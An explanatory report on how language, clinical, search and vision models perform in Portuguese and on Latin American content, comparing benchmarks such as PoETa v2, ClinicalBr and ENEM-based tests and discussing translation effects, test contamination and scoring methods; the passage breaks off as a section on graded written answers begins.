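# Performance gaps of language and vision models in Portuguese and in Latin America

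## What is being compared: models, languages and places

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to answer questions, translate and write. Related systems learn from pictures. Some name the objects in a photograph or draw maps from satellite images, and vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. Most widely used systems come from companies in the United States and China and learn mainly from English text. Researchers, many of them in Brazil, Chile and Portugal, have measured how much worse such systems do in Portuguese, on facts about Latin America and on images of the region. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what a study compares.

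### Languages and speakers

Portuguese is an official language in nine countries (Angola, Brazil, Cabo Verde, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique, Portugal, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Timor-Leste) and in Macao. *Portuguese sets its sights on global power status at the United Nations* (Palma, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate of more than 265 million speakers. Roughly four in five of them live in Brazil. Portugal has about ten million speakers, fewer than either Angola or Mozambique when second-language speakers are included. Brazilian Portuguese (language code pt-BR) and European Portuguese (pt-PT) are mutually intelligible but differ in pronunciation, everyday vocabulary and some grammar.

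Most people in the rest of Latin America speak Spanish. The country figures in Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025) add up to about 411 million native speakers in the region's eighteen Spanish-speaking countries and Puerto Rico, against 47 million in Spain. Only three-quarters of the population in Guatemala and two-thirds in Paraguay are native speakers of Spanish, chiefly because so many people there grow up with an Indigenous language. Latin America has about 560 Indigenous languages, according to a World Bank count cited in UNDP's *The wisdom in our words*. Such counts vary with the method. The World Bank counted 186 languages in Brazil, whereas the country's 2022 census found 295, a few of them with a single speaker, according to the national statistics agency's *2022 Census* (Peters and Loschi, 2025). Those 295 languages have 474,856 speakers in total, so models have very little written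 material to learn from. Tests of AI models in the region deal mostly with Portuguese and Spanish.

### How models learn and how researchers score them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar and facts to the extent that they help it predict. Fine-tuning, a much shorter later stage, trains the model to follow instructions using chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers.

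Developers can also take an already trained model, called the base model, and train it further to predict new text, which is called continued pretraining. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in the paper *Curió-Edu 7B*, did this with Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, using 100 billion tokens of Portuguese.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or images with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. Raw accuracy flatters a model on multiple-choice tests, since blind guessing among four options already earns 25%. Many results for Portuguese therefore use the Normalized Preferred Metric, or NPM, which Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *PoETa v2*, define as

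NPM = (score − score from guessing) / (maximum score − score from guessing)

A model that scores 62.5% on a four-option test gets an NPM of 0.5, which tables usually print as 50, and a model that guesses at random gets 0. The correction matters most when scores are averaged across tasks. Without it, random guessing would average 12.5% over a four-option task and an open-ended one, where guessing earns nothing. Models that do worse than chance get negative scores, as small models sometimes do on hard exams.

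### The label "Global North" and its limits

Much of this literature contrasts regional models with models from the "Global North", shorthand for the rich industrial countries. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, write that most prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, learn from Global North data. The label may well fit the data, but it is a poor description of who builds the models. Karmim and colleagues tested Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, but also Qwen and Kimi, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and diplomats usually place China in the Global South. PoETa v2 also covers Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates.

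Chinese models also did well in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), which compared models on exam questions in 91 languages. Among the open-weight models, two versions of Qwen ranked behind only Google's Gemma and ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Portugal presents the opposite difficulty. It is a rich European country, so the label suggests that models would serve it well, but *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) treats European Portuguese as the neglected variety, with far less text available than for Brazilian Portuguese.

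Many regional models are adapted from foreign ones. LatamGPT, a Latin American collaboration led from Chile, has released a model based on the American Llama-3.1-70B. Portugal's AMALIA starts from EuroLLM-9B, a European model. The Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) start from Qwen3, whose 151,000-token vocabulary the developers replaced with a Portuguese one of 49,000 tokens. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes further training of an English-dominant base as a common and cost-effective way to build a Portuguese model. There are exceptions, such as the first Tucano family, which was trained only on Portuguese, but its largest model has only 2.4 billion parameters.

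Studies often compare a regional model with the "Global North" model it was built from, and the result then reflects the added data more than the developers' location. "Global model" is a safer term for the general-purpose systems because it doesn't imply which country the developer is in.

### Four gaps that studies often run together

A poor result "in Portuguese" can reflect quite different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

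The **language gap** is the difference between a model's scores on the same task in English and in another language. For example, a question from Brazil's national bar exam tests Brazilian law whether it is asked in Portuguese or in a faithful English translation. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Portuguese, the error evidently comes from how it handles Portuguese, not from a lack of legal knowledge.

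A **local-knowledge gap** is the difference between a model's score on questions about one place and on comparable questions about another, whatever the language. Karmim and colleagues ask, for example, in which state the *memela*, a Mexican maize dish, is traditional (Puebla). A model can parse that question in Spanish or English and still be unable to answer it. *MSQA* (2026), which introduces a test in eleven language groups including Portuguese and Spanish, calls the mistake of inferring local knowledge from fluency the "Illusion of Cultural Alignment". Conversely, the older models tested in *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) often answered questions about China, India and Japan more accurately than questions about Germany or Spain, even though they worked better in Western languages.

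The **variety gap** is about national forms of one language. Simplício and colleagues wrote 70 sentences, each with a blank and two options for filling it. In "Vou à estação de ____ para comprar um bilhete" ("I am going to the ____ station to buy a ticket"), the options are *comboios*, the word for trains in Portugal, and *trem*, the Brazilian word. A model that picks *trem* for a reader in Lisbon has chosen a word that fits the meaning but belongs to Brazilian Portuguese, and a test that accepts either word would not detect this.

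**Geographic transfer**, the fourth, is how well a model trained on pictures of some places works on pictures of others. One example is mapping informal settlements from satellite photographs. *Neighbor-aware informal settlement mapping with graph convolutional networks* (2025) describes Rio de Janeiro's favelas as built mostly of exposed brick under ceramic or concrete roofs, and as more permanent than many informal settlements elsewhere. A network trained on flimsier settlements from another continent may miss a favela or mistake an ordinary brick district for one. *Mapping Rio de Janeiro's favelas* (2025) compares general-purpose networks with one trained only on satellite images for this task.

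The first two gaps are the hardest to keep apart, because researchers so often let a language stand for a place. A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, to borrow the example in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), and the right advice can differ among them. Romanou and colleagues deal with this by sorting questions according to how they depend on place:

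- *Region-agnostic* questions, such as those in mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere.
- *Region-conditional* questions have an answer that changes with the country. The voting age is 16 in Brazil and 18 in Portugal, so a question about it in Portuguese has no single answer until it names the country.
- *Region-anchored* questions concern one place, but English reference works cover the answer well. Major historical events are the usual case.
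- *Region-embedded* questions also concern one place, and the answer is hard to find outside local sources. Folk practices and home cooking belong here.

A low score on the region-agnostic questions suggests a language problem, while a drop from region-anchored to region-embedded questions suggests missing local knowledge. The labels are approximate. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, assigned them and agreed with human annotators on 76% of the questions they checked.

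Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, went a step further and tried to put a number on each effect. Portuguese and Spanish are not among their thirteen languages, but the method would carry over. They gave roughly 80 models two sets of questions, one that needs no local knowledge and one about local culture, each in English and in the local language. From the answers they estimated a model's ability in each of the four conditions, on a scale where the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus the question's difficulty. Then:

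proficiency effect = ability in the local language − ability in English, on questions without local content

raw gap = the same difference, on questions about local culture

knowledge access = raw gap − proficiency effect

For Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish and Dutch, the average raw gap was only −0.07 because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. These were a proficiency effect of −0.76, enough to turn an even chance of a correct answer into about one in three, and a knowledge-access effect of +0.68. On this account, the models had plenty of local knowledge and could access it more easily in the local language, but their weak command of the language hid it.

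The culture-free questions, however, were originally written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. Translation errors would lower the local-language score on the first set and the English score on the second, and both would inflate the estimate of knowledge access. Native speakers screened the cultural translations, which reduces the problem but probably does not remove it. Translation errors may also have affected one result from Romanou and colleagues, in which four commercial models all scored higher on the original questions than on GPT-5.5's English translations of them.

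### Where the gaps may come from

The most obvious possible cause is a shortage of text in the language, since a model trained on little Portuguese learns less about how to predict it. This should mostly widen the language gap. For pt-PT, it should also widen the variety gap, because there is much more Brazilian text.

A shortage of text about a place is different from a shortage of text in its language. A model could be trained on a vast amount of Portuguese that contains few pages on the cooking of one Brazilian state. Direct measurements of this kind of shortage are scarce. In the Curió work, Almeida and colleagues note that South America accounts for less than 2% of datasets and benchmarks on the sharing platform Hugging Face, a share that has been falling. This figure counts what researchers publish, so it is at best suggestive of what companies train on.

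Vision models can do worse because the same kind of thing looks different from one country to another, as roofs in favelas do, and more text would not help.

Faults in the tests can also make a gap look larger than it is, or hide one. Machine translation can make a question unclear or unnatural, and the content may be foreign to the region. Romanou and colleagues class three multilingual versions of MMLU, a widely used English exam collection, as US-centric, so a good Portuguese score on any of them shows little about how well a model knows Brazil. Almeida and colleagues translated or adapted 32 of the 44 tasks in PoETa v2 from English and drew only 12 from native Portuguese material. Native questions can also be flawed. Karmim and colleagues used a language model to write questions from Wikipedia articles, and one of their published samples, on the origin of the dance music *cumbia*, opens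 with "According to the article", which makes no sense to a model answering from memory.

To measure gaps in text, researchers ask models the same questions in Portuguese and English, collect exams, laws and proverbs written in Brazil, write questions about Latin American culture and events, or build tests around differences between national varieties of a language. For images, they use photographs, questions and captions about pictures, and satellite maps. Others add regional data to an existing model and see what changes, which raises the question of how much data, computing and money this takes.

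## The same questions asked in Portuguese and in English

The most direct way to measure a language gap is to ask a model the same questions in English and in Portuguese and compare the scores. This requires translating the questions, and a bad translation lowers the score just as the model's weak Portuguese does.

### General knowledge and reasoning

PoETa v2 contains the broadest comparison of this kind. Almeida and colleagues took some of its 44 Portuguese tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of English tests. These tasks cover analogies, logical fallacies, general knowledge, distinguishing causation from correlation, and matching a line of code to a description of what it does. Almeida and colleagues report scores for 27 models on both the Portuguese versions and the English originals.

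The scores are in NPM, which corrects for guessing and so makes the gap between two languages somewhat larger than the difference in the percentage of correct answers. A model that answers 70% of a four-option test correctly in English has an NPM of (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.60, or 60 points. If the same model gets 67% in Portuguese, its NPM is 56, so a gap of three points in accuracy becomes four points in NPM. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing earns 50%, the same gap becomes six points.

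Almeida and colleagues report that English leads by 3.5 points on average. Individual models are scattered widely around that figure.

| Model | Portuguese | English | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 1B | 20.5 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 1 7B | 14.0 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.3 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 1 7B | 36.9 | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 55.2 | 55.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 52.8 | 2.6 |
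| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.5 | 62.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 64.7 | 74.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 | 72.2 | 4.5 |
| Sabiá 3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | −3.4 |

(The number with a B is the model's size in billions of parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, and neither their sizes nor Sabiá 3's are public.)

Llama 1 loses about half its score in Portuguese, roughly as expected, since Meta had filtered non-English text out of its training data. Llama 2, at the same size, has almost no gap. Four of the 27 models score higher in Portuguese than in English, though Qwen 2 1.5B does so by only 0.6 points. Two of the four, Curió 7B and Sabiá 3, are Brazilian models that specialize in Portuguese. Sabiá 3 comes from Maritaca AI, where several of the PoETa v2 researchers work.

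A model with a small gap between its English and Portuguese scores can still do poorly in Portuguese. Llama 2 7B has a gap of 0.4 and Qwen 1 7B has a gap of 6.9, yet Qwen scores higher in Portuguese, 36.9 against 29.3. The Portuguese score is therefore more useful for choosing a model for Brazilian users, while the gap helps explain why a score is low.

Almeida and colleagues also conclude that the gap narrows as models grow, from 5.1 points for models under 5 billion parameters to 4.3 for those of 7 or 8 billion and 3.8 for those of 10 billion or more. These figures have an arithmetical problem. If the groups covered all the models, their averages could not all be higher than the overall average of 3.5. Recomputing the averages from the individual scores, and counting a Portuguese lead as negative, gives this:

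| Model size | Models | Reported gap | Recomputed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 billion | 10 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 7–8 billion | 10 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion or more | 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Not public | 3 | none | 1.0 |
| All | 27 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

One gets the reported 4.3 only by leaving out Curió 7B and Sabiá 7B, the two models of that size with extra Portuguese training. The reported 3.8 requires ignoring the minus sign on Qwen 2.5 14B, which counts its lead in Portuguese as a gap in favor of English. The three commercial models have a small average gap and belong to none of the size groups, but they lower the overall average. Together these choices explain how every size group could have a larger average gap than the models overall.

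The recomputed gap still shrinks with size, but the pattern is weaker than it looks. The 10-billion group has only four models, and Qwen 3 14B alone accounts for most of its gap, while the other three average 0.9 points. The trend also differs between model families. In Falcon 3 the gap falls from 10.5 and 7.7 points in the two smallest models to 0.7 and 2.4 in the two largest, whereas in Qwen 3 it rises with size, from 1.2 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.3, 5.5 and then 9.5 at 14 billion. A model's generation seems to matter at least as much as its size. Among Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.8 billion parameters, the gap was 9.1 points in the first generation and has stayed below 3 in every generation since. This is presumably because the later models saw more Portuguese text, but Alibaba has not published the details needed to confirm it.

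### Clinical cases from Brazilian journals

Exam-style questions poorly represent the work people may give a model. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) instead used medical case reports, in which doctors describe how they diagnosed and treated a patient. They collected 7,177 candidate reports from 28 journals in SciELO, an open-access library of Latin American research, and kept 2,892. A language model then divided the text of each report into four fields: presentation, test results, diagnosis and treatment. Every case in the resulting dataset, ClinicalBr, exists in both Portuguese and English.

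The tested model receives a case with the answer removed and has to do one of four things:

- name the diagnosis;
- list the diagnoses that a doctor should consider, known as the differential diagnosis;
- recommend tests;
- plan the treatment, this time knowing the diagnosis.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, marks each diagnosis right or wrong. Software matches every item in the two lists to a code in a standard medical vocabulary and compares the result with a reference list. The score is F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the reference items and few others. Judges rate the treatment from 1 to 5.

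Souza and colleagues tested four models. MedGemma-27B is an open Google model with extra medical training, and Sabiá-4 is a later model from Maritaca AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini both work through a problem at length before answering.

To judge whether a difference between the languages could be chance, Souza and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. For DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses it works like this:

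1. For each of the 2,135 cases, subtract the Portuguese mark from the English mark. The result is 1 if only the English answer was right, −1 if only the Portuguese answer was right, and 0 if the two got the same mark.
2. Average these differences. The average is 0.075, an English lead of 7.5 points.
3. Draw 2,135 cases at random from the same set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some cases come up several times and others never. Average the differences again.
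4. Repeat the draw many times, sort the averages, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. Those that remain run from 0.053 to 0.096, which is the 95% confidence interval.

Pairing the marks for each case narrows the interval because a hard case is hard in both languages, and subtracting one mark from the other removes that shared difficulty. Treating the English and Portuguese marks as two independent samples would give a wider interval, roughly 0.045 to 0.105. The width of the paired interval implies that DeepSeek-R1's two answers got different marks in about a quarter of the cases, with around 17% right only in English and around 9% right only in Portuguese. Some of this disagreement would appear even if the model answered twice in the same language, since its answers vary between attempts.

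When an interval excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of cases, but it could still be due to a fault that affects all the cases alike, such as a poor translation method or a judge that is more lenient in one language.

The English lead over Portuguese, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, was as follows. A negative number means the Portuguese score was higher, and an asterisk marks an interval that includes zero.

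| Model | Naming the diagnosis | Listing possible diagnoses | Recommending tests | Planning treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 12.1 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Sabiá-4 | 10.7 | −0.3* | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| o3-mini | 8.1 | −0.5* | −0.4* | −1.6 |

Models were clearly better at naming the diagnosis in English than in Portuguese. Even o3-mini, the most accurate model, went from 55.8% in Portuguese to 63.9% in English. English has no consistent lead in the other three tasks, but each has complications.

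On differential diagnosis, MedGemma did better in English and DeepSeek-R1 did better in Portuguese, while the other two models showed no clear difference. For recommending tests, the results table has Portuguese slightly ahead for all four models, but the discussion contradicts it with different scores that put English ahead for three. All of these scores are below 0.10. Doctors in the original reports ordered 6.6 tests on average, while Sabiá-4 recommended 19.1, and a sensible test that the doctors did not order is marked wrong. With scores this low, a language gap could easily go undetected.

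The Portuguese lead in treatment was an artifact of one judge. Souza and colleagues had three models rate the treatment plans, and Portuguese plans did better only under Qwen-2.5-72B. When the three judges' scores were pooled, the medical accuracy of the plans differed by no more than half a point between languages. For diagnosis, however, Souza and colleagues relied on a single judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Marking a diagnosis right or wrong is less subjective than rating a plan from 1 to 5, and the lead of 7 to 12 points in diagnosis is much larger than the artifact in the treatment scores, but a second judge would have made this central result more reliable.

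Souza and colleagues attribute the pattern to retrieval rather than reasoning. They suggest that the models learned medicine mostly from English text, so an English description makes the right disease easier to retrieve, and that models that reason at length can partly compensate. This is plausible, and the two reasoning models did have the smallest gaps. But a comparison of four models that also differ in size and training is limited evidence, and Sabiá-4 does not fit this explanation well. Its developers trained it further on Portuguese, including many legal texts, yet it had the second-largest gap in favor of English. Extra training on non-medical Portuguese may do little for medical recall.

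The gap may not really disappear on the list tasks. The published examples show reference lists in Portuguese, so the matching software has to use the medical codes to match English answers to Portuguese references. If it makes more errors with English answers than with Portuguese ones, the scores would understate or hide a real English lead.

ClinicalBr also tested local knowledge. On the 219 cases labeled tropical, all four models named the diagnosis more accurately than on the full set, in both languages. In Portuguese, Sabiá-4 rose from 43.4% to 51.3% and DeepSeek-R1 from 54.1% to 60.1%. Souza and colleagues had expected the models to do worse on tropical diseases, on the grounds that there is less English text about them. The likely explanation is that dengue, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis have a large international literature, much of it in English. The label is also broad. Tuberculosis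 accounts for 71 of the 219 cases, and only 124 carry the narrower tag "endemic to Brazil". Diseases common in Brazil can also be well known elsewhere, so this result has little bearing on knowledge confined to the country.

A published example about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, shows how noisy the data can be. Souza and colleagues had filtered out reports on more than one patient, yet this report describes its patient as being of both sexes and aged between 36 and 75, so it evidently covers a series of patients. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified complications of chikungunya from the Portuguese version but attributed the illness to an enterovirus when given the English version.

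They also checked whether the models might have memorized the cases by comparing accuracy across the publication years 2015 to 2024, and found it about the same in every year. This comparison would reveal memorization if a model had been trained on only the older articles, but not if it had been trained on nearly all of them.

### Search and sentence similarity

Search engines and document assistants depend on sentence encoders, models that turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Developers often pick an encoder by its ranking on MMTEB, a benchmark that averages over many languages, and hope that the ranking holds for their own language. Okamura, Alcoforado and Costa (2026) tested this for Portuguese in *Beyond Multilingual Averages*. They ran 17 encoders on 14 Portuguese datasets from MMTEB, a set they called MTEB-PT.

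Eight of the encoders had complete MMTEB results, so their places in the two rankings can be compared. How well the multilingual ranking predicts the Portuguese one depends on the task. For judging how similar two sentences are, the same two encoders led both rankings and no encoder moved more than two places. The rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) is 0.86. For sorting texts into categories, such as hate speech or positive and negative tweets, it is 0.69. The rankings differ most for reranking (putting a short list of search results in the best order), where one of the multilingual E5 encoders rose five places and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell sharply.

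Rank changes exaggerate the differences between models, however. Six of the eight encoders scored between 83.8 and 85.8 on Portuguese reranking, so a model can climb several places by gaining a point. PoETa v2 and ClinicalBr try to hold the task fixed across languages, but this comparison does not, because the multilingual average includes datasets that have no Portuguese counterpart. Some of the rank changes may therefore have nothing to do with language.

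The task affected the results more than whether the ranking was multilingual or Portuguese. Serafim-900m, an encoder made for Portuguese, scored 86.7 on sentence similarity, well ahead of every multilingual model in the comparison. On retrieving documents from a large collection, it scored 54.9, while most of the multilingual encoders scored above 70. It reads only the first 128 tokens of a text, which is enough for a sentence but not for a web page. Commercial encoders had the highest retrieval scores, 87 to 91, but Okamura and colleagues could afford to run them on only a fifth of one of the three retrieval datasets. They also suspect that the companies had trained on some of the test data.

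### Scores that developers publish for their newest models

The models in PoETa v2 and most of those in ClinicalBr are old by the standards of late 2026. For newer models, the best evidence comes from the companies that develop them, mainly as scores on translations of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English.

Anthropic has published such figures for several generations of its Claude models. In early 2025, its *Multilingual Support* page gave raw scores of 90.1% in English and 86.5% in Brazilian Portuguese for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 81.5% and 77.1% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later versions of the page give each language's score as a percentage of the English score, and the older figures can be converted to the same form to make a series.

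| Claude model | Portuguese score as a share of English |
|---|---|
| 3.5 Haiku | 94.6% |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.1% |
| Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | 97.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.2% |
| Fable 5.2 | 99.4% |

According to the current table on Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, the gap has almost closed in the company's strongest public model, which reaches 99.4% of its English score in Portuguese. If a model scores 94% in English, that means 93.4% in Portuguese, or about six more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 36 more. Smaller models still have larger gaps, as in PoETa v2, but models do better in Portuguese than in less widely written languages. In Yoruba, for example, Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% of its English score.

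The early figures in the series come from a version of MMLU that professional translators produced in 14 languages, while the current ones come from Global-MMLU, a different set of translations, so part of the improvement may be due to the change of test. Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any one score. That is more than the remaining gap for Fable 5.2, so if the excluded questions differ between English and Portuguese, Fable 5.2's true figure could be a little higher or lower than 99.4%.

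OpenAI's figures are less useful for comparing Portuguese with English. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 91.0% in Portuguese on a professionally translated MMLU, the same as GPT-5. Portuguese tied for second among the fourteen languages, just behind Spanish at 91.3%, but the table has no English score. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no section on multilingual performance.

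Outside testers can best judge whether Google's Gemini 4 has as small a gap as Claude, because they can run every company's models in the same way. One such test, *Benchmark multilíngue de modelos de IA* by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compares leading models in sixteen languages, including Portuguese and English, on a reduced version of Global-MMLU.

All these figures come from multiple-choice exams, on which the best models now get few questions wrong in any major language, so the exams can hardly show a large gap. ClinicalBr suggests that a gap can persist in harder, open-ended work, where o3-mini was still 8 points worse at naming a diagnosis in Portuguese than in English. But o3-mini dates from early 2025, and the gap on translated exams has shrunk a good deal since then. The 2026 models from the largest developers may well have narrowed the clinical gap too, though confirming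 this would require running ClinicalBr on them.

### What translation does to the result

If translators garbled 5% of the questions so badly that a model could only guess, the model would lose 5% of its NPM. At an English score of 60, that is 3 points, nearly the whole average gap in PoETa v2. A modest rate of bad translations could therefore produce a language gap even in a model that handles Portuguese as well as English.

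Every model in PoETa v2 got the same translations, so translation errors should hurt all of them in proportion. Yet Falcon 3 7B lost only 0.7 points out of 55.9 in Portuguese, and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 0.6 out of 58.0, about 1% in each case. Unless these two models are better in Portuguese than in English, which seems unlikely for Falcon at least, outright translation errors cannot lower scores by much more than that. The 13.3 points that Llama 1 lost must be due almost entirely to the model itself.

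Awkward wording is harder to rule out as a cause. A translation that follows English sentence structure too closely is unlike the Portuguese that models learn from, and a strong model may still understand it when a weak one does not. This could explain some of the 10-point gaps in the smallest models. Other questions are still clear after translation but keep their foreign setting. One PoETa v2 task includes a question about whether people in the armed forces may wear a beard, along with a passage about the United States. A Brazilian reader would naturally assume the question is about Brazil.

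Translation can also make a question easier. Some classic tests ask what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." In English, "it" could refer to either object, so the reader has to think about sizes. In Portuguese, *troféu* is masculine and *mala* is feminine, so a translator who writes *ele* ("he") for "it" reveals the answer. Measured gaps on such tasks would be too small, or even reversed.

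The direction of translation also matters. PoETa v2 and MMLU were translated from English to Portuguese, so translation faults count against Portuguese. ClinicalBr was mostly translated the other way, since most of the journals publish in Portuguese, although some publish Brazilian cases in English. Losses in translation there should mostly lower the English score, but English still led by 7.5 to 12.1 points on diagnosis. This makes the lead more convincing than an equally large one on a test translated from English.

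The remaining problem is that a model may have seen the English questions and their answers during training, since BIG-Bench and MMLU have been on the public internet for years. A model that has memorized a question in English may not recognize it in Portuguese, so only its English score rises, and the result looks like a language gap. Almeida and colleagues raise this possibility for Qwen 3. Between Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3 14B, the English score on the BIG-Bench tasks rose by 12.2 points and the Portuguese score by 1.2. The newer model beat both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in English but lost to both in Portuguese. Alibaba may instead have trained Qwen 3 on much more English reasoning material, which helped less in Portuguese. Almeida and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right because the training data are not public.

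Leaked questions could also shrink the gap. Global-MMLU is public in all its languages, including Portuguese, and a model that had seen the English and Portuguese versions would score well on both. A ratio of 99.4% would then partly reflect memorization and overstate how well the model handles Portuguese it has not seen before. Questions originally written in Portuguese avoid translation, but they can also leak into training data.

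## Exams, laws and proverbs written in Brazil

Researchers can avoid translation errors by using a native benchmark, a test that speakers of a language wrote in that language. Brazil has plenty of material for this because it selects university students, lawyers, judges and many civil servants by public exam, and the organizers usually publish the questions and official answers.

These questions have no English version, which makes low scores hard to interpret. If a model scores 70% on a Brazilian exam, the score alone can't show how much of the 30-point loss comes from weak Portuguese, limited knowledge of Brazil or the difficulty of the questions. A high score is more informative because it limits how large the language gap can be. A model that scores 95% in Portuguese could gain at most five points on the same questions in English.

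### School-leaving and university entrance exams

The largest source is ENEM (Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio), the national exam at the end of secondary school, which many universities use for admission. More than four million students took it in 2024. It has an essay and 180 multiple-choice questions, 45 each in languages, humanities, natural sciences and mathematics. Each question has five answer choices, so random guessing scores about 20%.

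*BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,095 multiple-choice questions from the 2018 to 2023 entrance exams of Brazil's two leading universities, the University of São Paulo (USP) and Unicamp. It tests models on the 638 questions without images. GPT-4, then the strongest model, got 74.8%. The average student got 52.1%, and admission to medicine, the most competitive course, required 86.3%. The student figures cover the whole exam, including the questions with images, so the comparison is approximate. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) adds two more years of exams and written captions for the images.

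Models have improved considerably since then. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on 4,515 text-only questions from ENEM and four university entrance exams. OpenAI's o3 Pro answered 94.6% correctly. Averaged over all twenty models, accuracy was 86.2% on ENEM but 61.4% on the entrance exam of a military engineering school. By subject, accuracy ranged from 93.9% in the humanities to 62.7% in mathematics.

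The questions and answer keys are public, so Godoy treats these scores as upper bounds on how well the models would do on unseen questions. But memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done about as well in mathematics as in history. In the BLUEX tests, the models also did at least as well on the 2023 exams as on older ones, even though the 2023 exams were too recent to be in their training data.

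### Students as a yardstick

When an exam has no English version, models can instead be compared with the people who sat it. Godoy found that all twenty models beat the average student on ENEM 2024 in languages, humanities and natural sciences. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below the average student only in mathematics.

The average student is a rather arbitrary standard in a country as unequal as Brazil. Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, divided the candidates of ENEM 2022 into eight socioeconomic levels, based on family wealth, parents' education and similar information. The share of correct answers at the two extremes was:

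| Subject | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 68% | 90% |
| Humanities | 66% | 88% |
| Natural sciences | 24% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 27% | 68% |
| All | 47% | 77% |

A model that scores 65% is 18 points above the poorest students and 12 points below the richest. In natural sciences, the poorest students scored barely above chance, so outscoring them there means little.

ENEM grades are not simple counts of correct answers either. INEP, the government institute responsible for the exam, uses item response theory, which estimates a candidate's proficiency from which questions they got right. In the version that ENEM uses, the probability of a correct answer is

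P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's proficiency, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker candidates, and c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly. If c is 0.2 and a is 1, a candidate whose proficiency equals the question's difficulty has a 60% chance of getting it right. The chance is about 90% for a candidate two units higher on the proficiency scale and about 30% for one two units lower.

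INEP estimates a, b and c from students' answers, and then estimates the θ that fits each candidate's answers. The average candidate gets about 500 points on the final scale, according to Itabira Online, a regional news site. Two candidates with the same number of correct answers can receive different grades. If one of them missed the easy questions but got several hard ones right, the formula treats those correct answers as probable guesses and gives less credit for them.

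In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto applied INEP's official values to the answers of language models and found that models with similar accuracy could differ by more than one standard deviation in proficiency within a subject area. *Class of LLMs* does the same for 22 models on 90 questions from ENAMED, the 2025 national exam for medical graduates. The leading commercial models did best there too.

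Such a proficiency estimate is harder to interpret for a model, because the difficulty values come from students and the method assumes that what is hard for students is also hard for models. Locatelli and colleagues compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, an early model from Maritaca AI, with those of students in each socioeconomic group and found that the models' answers did not resemble any group's. The formula treats a correct answer to a hard question as a likely guess if the model missed an easy one, though the model may just have different strengths from a student.

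### Written answers and the models that grade them

Multiple-choice exams do not test whether a model can write an answer in good Portuguese, which matters a great deal in practice. Three newer benchmarks use the written stages of Brazilian exams, and all rely on LLM judges because paying people to grade thousands of essays is expensive.

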